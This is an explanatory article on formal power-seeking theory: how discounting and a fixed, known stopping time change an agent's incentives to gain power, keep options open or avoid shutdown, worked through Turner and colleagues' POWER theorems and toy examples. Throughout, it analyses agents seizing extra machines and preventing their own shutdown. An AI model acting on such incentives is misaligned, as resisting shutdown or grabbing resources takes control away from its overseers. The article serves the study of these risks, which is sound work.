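# How the time left before a known stop changes an agent's incentives to seek power and keep options open

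## What do power, options and horizon mean for an agent that will be stopped?

The theory of power-seeking in artificial agents is about the trade-off between pursuing a goal directly and first gaining resources, control or freedom of choice in order to pursue it better afterwards. Resources and control help only later, so the time the agent has left ought to matter. For example, a program whose only goal is to find new prime numbers runs on one computer and finds one prime an hour. Its operator will delete it after a known number of hours, the program cannot change that time, and primes found by anyone afterwards don't count towards its goal. Each hour, the program can either search with the machine it has or spend the hour taking over two more machines, after which it finds three primes an hour.

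Having little time left can make an agent either less or more inclined to seize power. Machines that the program takes over in its final hour find no primes, so a program close to deletion should leave them alone and spend the time searching. But suppose an administrator would lend the extra machines on request, after a day's wait. A program with a month left can file the request, while one with five hours left can get the machines only by taking them now. A penalty that would arrive after the deletion wouldn't deter it either. Which effect is stronger depends on details such as how long a takeover lasts and how much the machines add.

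### Where the idea comes from

The standard explanation of why a prime-finding program would have a use for other people's machines goes back to Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the same argument, uses the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standard being switched off is a very bad outcome and worth preventing. More space, time, energy and matter would also help it, as they would help with almost any goal.

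The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and in a footnote he grants that an agent which heavily discounts later results may have no reason to invest in new technology. Both remarks favour the first expectation, that a short future weakens the motive to pursue such goals.

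The thesis is not settled. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test it on an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds biases toward certain kinds of choice, including choices that preserve the agent's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and choices that leave less to chance, which Bostrom did not list. Other critics suspect that the worry projects human instincts onto machines, and answering them requires a model without instincts.

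### States, rewards and the last step

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which, at each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, then receives a numerical reward as the environment moves to a new state. The state must include everything about the present that affects what happens next. For the prime-finder, the state is the number of machines it controls. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal value of a state is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from that state.

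Many models also reduce later rewards using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps from now counts for γᵏ of its full value. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent. An agent with γ near 0 gives almost no weight to anything after the next reward, but as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates finite-horizon tasks, which last for a fixed number of steps, from episodic tasks, which last until the agent reaches a terminal state. An agent may be able to avoid a terminal state. The prime-finder's deletion comes after a fixed number of steps, so the agent cannot avoid it.

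When the number of steps is fixed, backward induction finds the best policy. As *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes it, the procedure starts with the agent's last decision and finds the best action for every situation the agent might then be in, uses those answers to solve the second-to-last decision, and continues back to the present. Two hours of the prime-finder's run can show how this works, with illustrative numbers worked out for this reference.

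Start with one hour left. A program with one machine gets 1 prime if it searches and 0 if it takes over more machines, so it searches, and its optimal value is 1. A program that already has three machines searches and gets 3. Now step back to two hours left, with one machine. Searching yields 1 prime now, plus the 1 that the last hour is worth to a one-machine program: 2 in all. Taking over the machines yields 0 now, plus the 3 that the last hour is worth to a three-machine program. So the takeover wins, 3 to 2. (With discounting, the comparison is 3γ against 1 + γ, and the takeover wins only if γ is above 1/2.)

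The program is in the same state at both moments, with one machine, but the best action is different. Gazi and colleagues state that with a finite horizon, the best policy generally changes as the steps run out, whereas with discounting and no fixed end, at least one best policy depends only on the current state. This causes much of the difficulty in applying power-seeking theory to agents with a deadline.

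### The definition of POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a formal theory on the decision process. Their starting point is an everyday one: power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power because it helps with many different goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals are out of reach. In a decision process a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, plays the part of a goal, and the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent could do by that goal from there. Averaging the optimal value over many reward functions therefore gives a first measure of power. Two corrections turn it into the quantity that Turner and colleagues write in capitals:

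$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $R$ is a reward function, $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution over reward functions, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value. The first correction subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent collects that reward for already being in $s$, which it cannot control.

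The remainder is the discounted sum of rewards from the next step on. Its weights, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a reward per step and can be compared across discount factors.

Two small cases illustrate the formula. In both, each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

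A dead end is a state the agent can never leave. The agent collects $R(s)$ there at every step, so the state's optimal value is $R(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the first reward gives $\gamma R(s)/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the scaling factor leaves $R(s)$. Since $R(s)$ is drawn uniformly with an average of 1/2, the dead end has POWER 1/2.

Now take a state from which the agent can settle, in one step and for good, in either of two states. For each reward function the best policy picks whichever of the two pays more, and the same cancellation leaves the larger of two uniform draws. Both draws fall below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the larger one has density $2x$, and its average is

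$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\frac{2}{3}.$$

With k permanent choices, the figure is k/(k+1), which is 3/4 for three choices and approaches 1 as k grows. Going from one choice to two adds 1/6, and going from two to three adds only 1/12.

POWER in these two states does not depend on γ, which measures how much the agent cares about the future. This holds only because the choices are immediate and permanent. Turner and colleagues also calculate POWER for a state where the agent can either stay put or step to a neighbour that sends it straight back. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. POWER in this state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which lies between 7/12 and 2/3.

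An agent in the dead end keeps collecting reward forever, though it can no longer affect how much. The dead end therefore doesn't model a stop like the prime-finder's deletion, after which the agent collects no reward. The sum in the POWER formula runs over infinitely many steps, and the formula doesn't include the number of steps left.

### Options, and what counts as seeking power

Turner and colleagues represent an "option" by how much discounted time the agent spends in each state if it follows a given policy, rather than by a single state it could reach. Some of these visit patterns add nothing to POWER. For example, an agent that can settle in either of two states could also alternate between them forever, but no reward function makes alternating strictly better than settling in the better of the two.

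A simpler measure would count reachable states. Empowerment, a concept from information theory, does roughly this in a deterministic world, where it is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can bring about n steps from now. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and they give an environment in which the answer alternates depending on whether n is even or odd. They also describe two environments that have equal empowerment at every n but differ in POWER. In one, the agent can secure a good intermediate state and a good later state independently, while in the other it has to trade one against the other. The objection about arbitrariness has less force for an agent with a fixed stop, because the stop supplies a natural n, but empowerment still misses the difference in trade-offs.

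An action counts as power-seeking only relative to another action, when it leads on average to states with higher POWER than the other does. The comparison depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only at the dead end, then the dead end has the most POWER of any state. The values 1/2 and 2/3 apply to the uniform distribution, and Turner and colleagues prove theorems that hold for most ways of shuffling rewards among states.

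Nor is the action that gains the most POWER always the one that most goals favour. The essay *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* has a homely example. College leads to a choice of two careers. Trade school leads to a third career, and a trade-school graduate can still go to college afterwards. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers open and carries more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two times out of three the agent should go straight to college, and trade school would be a waste of its time. Turner and colleagues compute a small environment with the same proportions, at γ = 1: the action that leads to POWER 3/4 is optimal for a third of reward functions, and the action that leads to POWER 2/3 is optimal for the other two thirds. Keeping options open and doing what most goals require can come apart even when time is unlimited. (What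 an agent gains by waiting to learn more before it commits, the subject of real options theory, is a separate matter again.)

### Several things called a horizon

The word "horizon" covers at least three properties of an agent, and arguments about deadlines go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The discount factor sets how much an agent cares about later reward. Gazi and colleagues describe discounting as a softened stop, because an agent with discount factor γ plans as if the process continued with probability γ after each step and otherwise ended. The expected number of rewarded steps is then 1/(1−γ), which they call the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9, it is ten steps.

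An agent with ten steps left nevertheless differs from a discounting agent with an effective horizon of ten, because its horizon shrinks with every step. After nine steps it has one left, while the discounting agent's effective horizon is still ten. Lowering γ therefore makes an agent equally short-sighted at every step, which doesn't capture how a fixed stop makes it more short-sighted as it runs.

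Bostrom argues in another footnote that an agent that discounts future resources exponentially would never reach a time after which further expansion is not worthwhile, even though the speed of light limits its expansion to a polynomial rate. Seen from today, the resources that a probe launched 100 million years from now would gather are worth almost nothing, but the resources needed to launch it are discounted by the same factor, so the balance between them is unchanged. A fixed stop does not reduce both sides equally, because the agent uses resources on an acquisition before the stop and loses whatever part of the gain would have come after it.

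An agent may care a great deal about the distant future and still be able to plan only k steps ahead. A reply to a reader's comment under *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* explains this distinction, since the comment had confused the planning limit with the discount factor. The reply also says that gaining power is a good heuristic for such an agent. That seems right, since an agent that cannot yet tell what it will need has reason to collect things that are useful for most purposes. This suggests that a near stop could remove one motive for gathering power, because once k or fewer steps remain, the agent can solve the rest of its problem exactly and no longer needs the heuristic.

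An agent's power also depends on how much it can compute. Turner and colleagues concede that there is a policy by which any reader picks the winning lottery ticket, and that it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win. They offer a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent can find. In their example, a left branch leads to two end states, both easy to reach. A right branch leads to three, but two of those each require finding a single action among an astronomical number of others. Under the original definition, with uniform rewards, the right branch has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. An agent that will never find the hidden actions can reach only one end state on the right, so that branch's power falls to 1/2 and going left becomes the power-seeking move.

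People who measure AI systems use "time horizon" in a fourth sense, to mean the length of task that a model can complete. This measures the model's ability, not its discount factor or the number of steps left before its stop, so a model that can complete very long tasks may still be one step from shutdown.

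## How does the discount factor change which actions gain power?

Suppose nobody will ever delete the prime-finding program, but it discounts later primes by a factor of γ per hour. Searching forever with one machine is worth 1/(1−γ). Spending the first hour on the takeover and then searching forever with three machines is worth 3γ/(1−γ). The takeover is better whenever γ is above 1/3, which is the only threshold for this goal.

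Turner and colleagues prove theorems about how many reward functions favour an action and which action leads to more POWER, the best future reward averaged over many goals. Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor γ, but they require two sets of routes to match step by step. Others require only the destinations to match, but they hold only in the limit where the agent doesn't discount at all.

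### Swapping rewards and counting

A small map shows the main argument, which relies on symmetry. From the start, an agent can go left into a corridor that ends in state L, or right into an equally long corridor that ends in a choice between M and N. Once the agent reaches L, M or N, it stays there forever.

If going left is strictly best under some reward function, then swapping the rewards of the two corridors, and those of L and M, makes going right strictly best, because the routes to L and M exchange values. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so no two reward functions become the same one when swapped. At least as many reward functions therefore favour right as favour left. Additional reward functions favour right because, when N is the best destination, right is best both before and after the swap. For example, if the corridors give no reward and the three end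 states give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, two of the six possible arrangements favour left and four favour right.

The value of γ doesn't affect this comparison, because the swapped routes take the same number of steps and discounting shrinks both by the same amount. Turner and colleagues can therefore state two of their results for every γ from 0 to 1. Under Proposition 6.6, one state tends to have at least as much POWER as another if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of everything worth doing from the other. Proposition 6.9 compares actions in the same way, and the action with more options tends both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal.

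Here, "tends" means that for any probability distribution over reward functions, the inequality holds for at least half of the distinct versions produced by shuffling the rewards among the states. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, shuffling changes nothing, so there is only one version and the inequality holds for it. The examples below come from the December 2020 version of the work, which assumed such draws throughout.

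The argument covers every γ only under strict conditions. The copy must match in timing as well as in number of options, so the argument would fail if the right corridor were one step longer than the left, even if it led to a thousand destinations. The two actions must also be the only ways into their respective parts of the map, because a passage from the left corridor to M would invalidate the swap.

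### What changes when the agent stops discounting

At γ = 1 the length of the corridor no longer matters, and a swap needs to match only where the agent ends up. Turner and colleagues describe each long-run outcome by the fraction of time the agent spends in each state over an endless run. The simplest outcome is settling in one state, and another is going round a loop of states. By proposition 6.12, a state from which the agent can reach more of these outcomes (again up to relabelling, and leaving out those that are never strictly best) tends to have more POWER at γ = 1. By theorem 6.13, policies with the highest average reward tend to end up in the larger of two sets of outcomes. It follows that these policies tend not to settle in any one given state if there are others to settle in (corollary 6.14).

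There are two ways to define what is optimal for an agent that doesn't discount. One is average reward per step, which ignores everything the agent collects in any finite stretch of time. The other is Blackwell optimality, after the mathematician David Blackwell: a policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for all discount factors from some point up to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that Blackwell-optimal policies always have the best average reward, but the reverse fails. If two roads lead to the same permanent state and one of them pays a bonus on the way, both have the same average, and only the one with the bonus is Blackwell-optimal. (MDPs are Markov decision processes.)

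The best-known application is to shutdown. In the December 2020 version, the agent moves around a map with eleven states where it could settle, one of which represents shutdown. With independent rewards, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best place to settle, so 10/11 of reward functions have Blackwell-optimal policies that avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues add that the fraction is still 10/11 if the agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent it, however complicated the prevention is.

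That last clause depends on γ being close to 1. For independent rewards, POWER and the share of reward functions favouring an action both change continuously with γ, so a strict inequality at γ = 1 still holds when γ is close enough to 1. But the theorem doesn't give a threshold for γ, and that threshold depends on how long the agent has to wait for its options.

### What a delay costs

A second example in the December 2020 version quantifies the effect of waiting. One state leads directly to two permanent choices, while another leads to a waiting state and then to three. Rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

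The first state has POWER 2/3 at every γ, the average of the better of two draws. For the second, the next reward is that of the waiting state, over which the agent has no control, and it averages 1/2. That single reward carries a fraction 1−γ of the total weight, and everything after it carries the remaining γ. From then on the agent has the best of three draws, averaging 3/4. So its POWER is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{3\gamma}{4}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{4},$$

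which exceeds 2/3 exactly when γ exceeds 2/3. A more patient agent has more power with three choices after a wait, and a less patient one has more with two choices now.

Turner and colleagues generalise the calculation to a wait of any length. After ℓ forced steps, a fraction 1−γ^ℓ of the weight has gone on rewards the agent couldn't influence, and only γ^ℓ is left for the power it has at the end. Combining this with k permanent choices, which have POWER k/(k+1), gives a general condition for beating two immediate choices, worked out for this reference:

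$$\gamma^{\ell}>\frac{k+1}{3(k-1)}.$$

| Forced wait | 3 choices at the end | 5 choices | Unlimited choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | γ above 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 steps | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 5 steps | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 10 steps | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The length of the wait matters much more than the number of options at the end of it. As the last column shows, no number of later options can make a one-step wait worthwhile for an agent with γ below 1/3. For a ten-step wait, the same is true of any agent with γ below about 0.9.

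POWER is an average over goals, but the share of goals that favour waiting depends on the discount factor in a similar way. In another example, the agent can settle immediately in a dead end, or step to a junction that leads to either of two permanent states. Turner and colleagues give the share of reward functions that favour the junction as (3+γ)/6. On a per-step scale, the junction route is worth (1−γ) times the junction's own reward plus γ times the larger of the two permanent states' rewards. Rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the chance that the dead end's reward falls below any given number in that range is that number. The share therefore equals the average worth of the junction route, (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3, which simplifies to (3+γ)/6. When γ is near 0, about half of the goals favour each route, because a very impatient agent considers only the next reward. At γ = 1, two thirds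 of the goals favour the junction.

The same reasoning shows how quickly the 10/11 figure for shutdown can fall. In an example worked out for this reference, the agent can either accept shutdown at once and collect that state's reward forever, or spend ℓ steps on prevention and then settle in the best of ten other states. The share of reward functions that favour prevention is 1/2 + (9/22)γ^ℓ. If prevention takes fifty steps, the share is about 75 percent at γ = 0.99 and barely more than 50 percent at γ = 0.9. It doesn't drop below one half, because an agent that barely values the future is as likely to prefer the first step of prevention as shutdown.

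### When a choice depends on γ at all

In some environments, the discount factor γ doesn't affect which policy is optimal. If every state leads to the same set of next states, no choice closes off another, so the best policy at any γ is to move to the available state with the highest reward. Theorem 5.3 of the December 2020 version gives an exact test for whether γ can change the optimal policy in deterministic environments.

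Suppose the agent can step from its present state to A or to B, and B leads in one step to some state C but A does not. Then the best action changes with γ for some reward function if either the agent can't enter C directly from its present state, or A leads neither back to itself nor to B. If no A, B and C meet these conditions, the best action from that state never changes with γ, whatever the rewards are. The either-or condition excludes cases where B would only be a detour. If the agent can enter C immediately and can also stay at A, it will go straight to C if it wants C and stay at A if it wants A, so it has no reason to take less reward at B first.

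The simplest map that passes the test offers a choice between A, which gives a reward of r forever, and B, which gives no reward for one step and then leads to C, which gives a reward of 1 forever. On a per-step scale, A is worth r and the route through B is worth γ. With r = 0.9, the agent chooses A until γ passes 0.9 and B from then on. So for every γ below 1, there are reward functions for which the best choice will still change as γ rises, namely those with r between γ and 1. These become rarer as γ approaches 1, so the choice can still have settled for most reward functions.

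Turner and colleagues remark that most deterministic environments pass the test easily. So in most of them, patience matters for some goals.

Lowering γ can make the pursuit of options less common among goals, but a related result shows that it can't rule it out. If a course of action is strictly best for some reward function at one discount factor, then at every other discount factor below 1 some reward function also makes it strictly best, and a random draw has a positive probability of picking such a function. One can construct such a function by keeping each state's optimal value fixed and computing the rewards that would produce those values at the new γ. For a very impatient agent, each state's reward becomes nearly equal to its old optimal value, so a state that was valuable because of what it led to now has a high reward of its own. Someone who rewards an impatient agent for reaching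 useful intermediate positions may therefore restore the incentive to pursue options.

### The two extremes, and a maze

When γ is near 0, only the next reward counts, so a state's POWER is the average of the best reward one step away. In a deterministic environment, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors, regardless of what those successors lead to.

At γ = 1 something less obvious happens. Turner and colleagues show that, where the agent is able to stay put, staying put already counts as seeking the maximum POWER. The reason is a general inequality between the POWER of a state and that of the states after it:

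$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\gamma\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the average reward of a state, and $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. At γ = 1 the first term disappears, so the agent has at least as much POWER now as any action could bring it. If it could get hold of the machines later, it already has the power they confer, because delay does not reduce their value. Below γ = 1, moving closer to its options increases the agent's POWER. In the example with the waiting state, moving from the first state to the one where the three choices open raises POWER by (1−γ)/4, which is 0.125 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0025 at γ = 0.99. Settling permanently in one of the three lowers POWER from 3/4 to 1/2 at any γ. As agents become more patient, power-seeking in this formal sense becomes less about acquiring things and more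 about keeping the ability to acquire them.

A maze of square cells, in which the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring open cell, shows how POWER changes between the extremes of the discount factor. At γ = 0.01, POWER depends almost entirely on the number of moves available. The limiting formula gives 2/3 for a dead end (stay or go back), 3/4 for a corridor and 4/5 for a junction of three corridors, and the computed values are about equal at all the junctions, wherever they are in the maze. At γ = 0.99, a junction whose farthest cell is seven steps away has more POWER than one whose farthest cell is ten or more steps away, though both offer the same number of moves. POWER now peaks at a few cells near the centre of the whole maze instead of at many local junctions. The same contrast appears on an irregular map of 220 cells.

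These results come from drawing reward functions at random, solving the maze exactly for each one, and averaging the optimal values. They are not observations of trained agents, which may plan badly or have learned only part of the maze. The word "concentrate" can also mislead, because each map's colours run from its own lowest value to its own highest, so small differences can look large. Turner and colleagues prove that two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by less than (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Central cells do have the most POWER for a patient agent, but only by a small margin, because every move in the maze is reversible and the agent can reach the centre from anywhere in a few steps, a delay it discounts very little.

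### More POWER, but fewer goals in favour

The previous section described a case at γ = 1 in which the action that gains more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals. Impatience can also make the action that gains more POWER optimal less often than the alternative, but for a different reason. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample at γ = 0.12 in which going right leads to a state with further choices, and therefore to more POWER at every γ, while going up leads to a state with no further choices. The rewards are skewed towards the top of the range, so that a draw falls below x with probability x². They report that optimal policies go up more often than right under these conditions.

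The size of the effect is doubtful because the printed share, about 91 percent, looks like a misprint. At γ = 0.12, all the rewards after the next one can add at most γ/(1−γ), or about 0.136, so going up can be optimal only if the reward for the state on the right exceeds the reward for the state above by at most that much. According to a calculation made for this reference, this holds for only about 66 percent of reward functions under the stated distribution.

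The effect is real, though small. Take a map on which going up leads to a dead end and going right leads through two waiting states to a choice of two permanent ones. With the same skewed rewards and γ = 0.12, going up is optimal for about 51 percent of reward functions. Going right is optimal more often once γ passes roughly 0.43, and at γ = 1 it is optimal for two thirds of them. (These figures were also worked out for this reference.) Going up has the advantage at low γ because the rewards are skewed upwards, so a typical draw (median 0.71) is above the average one (mean 0.67). The dead end gives a single draw forever, while the route to the right combines several draws, which pulls its value towards the mean. The single draw therefore beats the combination slightly more than half the time, unless γ is high enough for the choice at the end of the route to make up the difference.

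With uniform rewards, the median and the mean are equal, and this particular advantage disappears. So which action most goals favour can depend on how rewards are distributed as well as on the map and γ. Turner and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the map can determine this in general. The swapping argument avoids the problem because it applies only where the two sides match exactly.

### Is the effect of patience monotone?

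In most of the examples so far, a higher γ means more interest in power, but this does not hold in general. It fails for POWER itself, for the share of goals and for the individual agent, so lowering γ does not always make an agent safer in this respect.

POWER can fall as γ rises. This happens in the state from the previous section whose only neighbour sends the agent straight back, because an impatient agent counts the neighbour's reward in full and ignores the trip back.

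As the discount factor γ increases, the share of goals that favour an action can rise and then fall. Turner and colleagues compare a dead end that the agent enters immediately with one that it enters after passing through another state, with no choices along either route. With uniform rewards, each route is best for half of the goals at every γ. With rewards skewed upwards, the share favouring the immediate dead end is one half when γ is near 0, peaks a few percentage points higher at γ = 1/2, and returns to one half at γ = 1. This happens because the longer route's value depends on essentially one state's reward at either extreme of γ, but is a weighted average of two states' rewards in between.

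A single agent can even change its mind and change it back. One equation in the proof of theorem 5.3 supplies an example, if its two sides are read as separate routes. The first route pays 0.1, then nothing for a step, then 1 forever. The second pays nothing, then 1 once, then nothing ever again. They are equally good when

$$0.1+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}=\gamma.$$

Turner and colleagues need only the first solution, at about 0.115, where the agent switches from the first route to the second. At another solution, about 0.435, it switches back. The least patient agents take the first route for the reward of 0.1, the most patient take it for the permanent stream of reward, and those in between take the second route for a single large reward that comes sooner. If the permanent stream represents a secure position of power, raising γ from 0.05 to 0.3 moves the agent off the route to that position,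 and raising it to 0.5 moves the agent back onto it.

Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this can happen any number of times. In their three-action example, the first action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later. The second gives nothing now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the step after, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². This is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the first action is optimal up to 1/4 and again from 1/2 on. The third action gives nothing now, then 8/3, then −16/9. Its value equals the first action's at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else. Someone who solved the problem at exactly 3/4 might therefore pick the third action, which is optimal there but at no greater γ.

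The general theorem needs only two policies. For any even number of values of γ between 0 and 1, however they are spaced, there is a decision process in which the two policies alternate as the only optimal one, switching at each of those values. The construction uses the fact that the discounted value of a fixed series of rewards is a polynomial in γ, with the rewards as its coefficients. For example, one can solve for rewards that make the polynomial cross the other policy's value at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

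Rewards chosen in this way prove that such reversals are possible, but are no evidence that they are common. The examples with randomly drawn rewards suggest that a higher γ usually favours options that take time to reach, and that the exceptions amount to a few percentage points. Relying on this pattern for a particular agent requires checking that agent's rewards.

Turner and colleagues show that the ranking of two courses of action from the same state can reverse at most 2|S|−1 times as γ goes from 0 to 1, where |S| is the number of states. So for a fixed reward function there is always a last switch, and above it every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik call that point the Blackwell discount factor and derive an upper bound on it from the number of states and the size and precision of the rewards and probabilities. For a process with just four states, no randomness,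 and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bound rules out further switches only once γ is within about 10⁻²⁸ of 1. The true last switch may come far earlier, and Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that sharper bounds are possible for particular processes.

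## Do the power-seeking theorems still apply when the stopping time is fixed and known?

The theorems still apply in part, and how much depends on whether the agent values what it collects along the way or the state it ends in. They assume a run that never ends. A discount factor below 1 can represent an unavoidable stop, but only one that comes at a random time.

### A random stop and a fixed one

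Gazi and colleagues' comparison of discounting to a softened stop is exact for an agent that doesn't discount but has a chance of 1−γ of being stopped for good after every step. The chance that it is still running after k more steps is γᵏ, so a reward of $r_k$ due at that point is worth γᵏ$r_k$ on average. Its expected total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k,$$

which is exactly what a discounting agent with no stop maximises. So the theorems for γ below 1 already cover an agent that is certain to stop eventually, provided it can't tell when and can't influence the chance. (If some action made the stop less likely, γ would differ from action to action, and a single discount factor could no longer represent it.)

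With a random stop of this kind, the chance of stopping at the next step is the same however long the agent has already run, so a discounting agent's effective horizon never shrinks. At γ = 0.9, an agent that is still running always has about a 35 percent chance of still running ten steps later. With a fixed stop ten steps away, that chance is zero, while the chance of still running after nine steps is 1. No constant γ can represent a fixed stop, because the chance of continuing is 1 at every step except the last, where it is 0.

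An agent can also discount future rewards and face a fixed stop. With n steps left, rewards after the stop would have carried a fraction γⁿ of the total weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, removing them changes the value of any plan by at most γⁿ on a per-step scale, so the agent still prefers one plan to another if the original margin was larger than γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, the missing rewards carry about 0.5 percent of the weight with fifty steps left and 59 percent with five. The results for an endless run therefore hold approximately for a discounting agent that is far from the stop, but if the agent doesn't discount, no number of remaining steps is large enough in general.

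### Adding the clock to the state

The prime-finding program's best action with one machine depends on the hours left, so if it always takes the same action when it has one machine, it can find fewer primes, even within a single run. Suppose each takeover attempt takes an hour and succeeds half the time. With three hours left, always searching yields 3 primes, and trying until an attempt succeeds yields 3.75 on average. Trying once and returning to searching after a failure yields 4 on average, but the program then has to act differently in the same state.

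Turner and colleagues define an agent's options by policies that choose one action per state, whatever the time. Their theorems apply to a fixed stop only if the time left is part of the state, so that "one machine, three hours left" and "one machine, one hour left" are different states. An environment with |S| states and n steps to go then becomes one with up to n|S| states. The agent can't return to any of them, because the time left always decreases.

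The theorems also require the process to continue forever after the clock reaches zero. The usual approach is to add an end state that the agent never leaves, but there are two reasonable ways to set it up, and they give different results. Turner and colleagues don't analyse this enlarged process. The results about it below, up to the discussion of agents that don't optimise, were worked out for this report.

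### When every path ends in the same stopped state

Primes count for the program only until its deletion, so the natural choice is to model deletion as a single stopped state that gives no reward. Under every policy, the program then runs for a finite number of steps and stays in that state forever after. Every policy's long-run average reward is therefore zero, however many primes the program finds, so all policies tie for the highest possible average reward.

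The average-reward results from the previous section are therefore still correct, but their conditions aren't met here. Theorem 6.13 compares larger and smaller sets of long-run outcomes, but a fixed stop leaves only one outcome. Corollary 6.14, which the argument for avoiding shutdown relies on, needs at least two states where the agent could settle.

POWER is also poorly scaled when the stopping time is fixed. Its scaling factor makes the discount weights sum to 1 over an infinite run, but when only n rewarded steps remain, their weights sum to 1−γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps left, that is just under 0.1. As γ approaches 1, the sum approaches zero, and so does the POWER of every state. Dividing by the number of steps left instead would give a more useful measure.

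The program can still have a reason to avoid an early shutdown. If someone switched it off after 5 of its 100 hours, it would lose 95 hours of primes. A finite loss like this, however large, doesn't change the long-run average.

The theorems that hold at every γ apply better here, provided the states are defined carefully. Suppose that a program switched off early passes through a separate "off" state for each remaining hour before it reaches the common stopped state. For any path the program could have taken had it stayed on, we can swap the reward of each off state with that of the running state at the same hour. Both paths reach the stopped state at the same time, so they match step for step. Whenever early shutdown was strictly best before the swap, staying on is strictly best after it. Proposition 6.9 then applies, and for any γ at least half of the reshuffled reward functions favour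 staying on.

The proposition applies only if the program has exactly two actions at that moment, because any third action would be another way into the common stopped state, which the proposition rules out. The reshuffling also produces some odd goals, such as a reward for being off specifically at three o'clock.

### When the end state records how things stood

In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the game enters a "game over" state when a ghost catches the player. This state shows the final configuration of the maze, so different games can end in different states. Going left means immediate death, while going right leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. An agent maximising average reward would therefore go right under most reward functions over states, even though few of those functions resemble the game's actual score.

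The same device works for an agent with a fixed stop and a final-state reward, which depends only on the state reached at the stop. If the final configuration is treated as frozen forever after the stop, the average reward over the endless run equals the reward of that configuration. The endless run is only a mathematical device, so the agent doesn't have to keep collecting reward after the stop. The average-reward theorems then apply again, and the options they count are the configurations the agent can reach by the stop.

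An agent stands at a fork. The left branch is a room of four cells, where the agent can move between any two cells in one step. The right branch is a corridor of five cells leading to a hall of forty, where it can also move freely between cells. The agent can stay put in any cell but can't return to the fork. Its goal depends only on where it is at the stop. If each cell has an independent random reward, the share of goals that favour going right equals the share of cells it can reach by the stop that lie on the right.

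| Steps left at the fork | Reachable on the left | Reachable on the right | Goals favouring right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 7 or more | 4 | 45 | 92% |

With no stop and no discounting, 92 percent of goals favour the right, but with two steps left, two thirds favour the left. The share favouring the right then rises back to one half at the last step, when each direction offers a single cell. The hall makes a difference only when the agent has time to enter it and choose a place, so with six steps left, even a hall of a million cells would have no effect.

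The agent's reason to avoid early shutdown also returns under this setup. If it is switched off, only one configuration can result, but if it keeps running, it can usually bring about several. This difference disappears once each of its remaining choices leads to only one configuration.

### Agents that don't find the best policy

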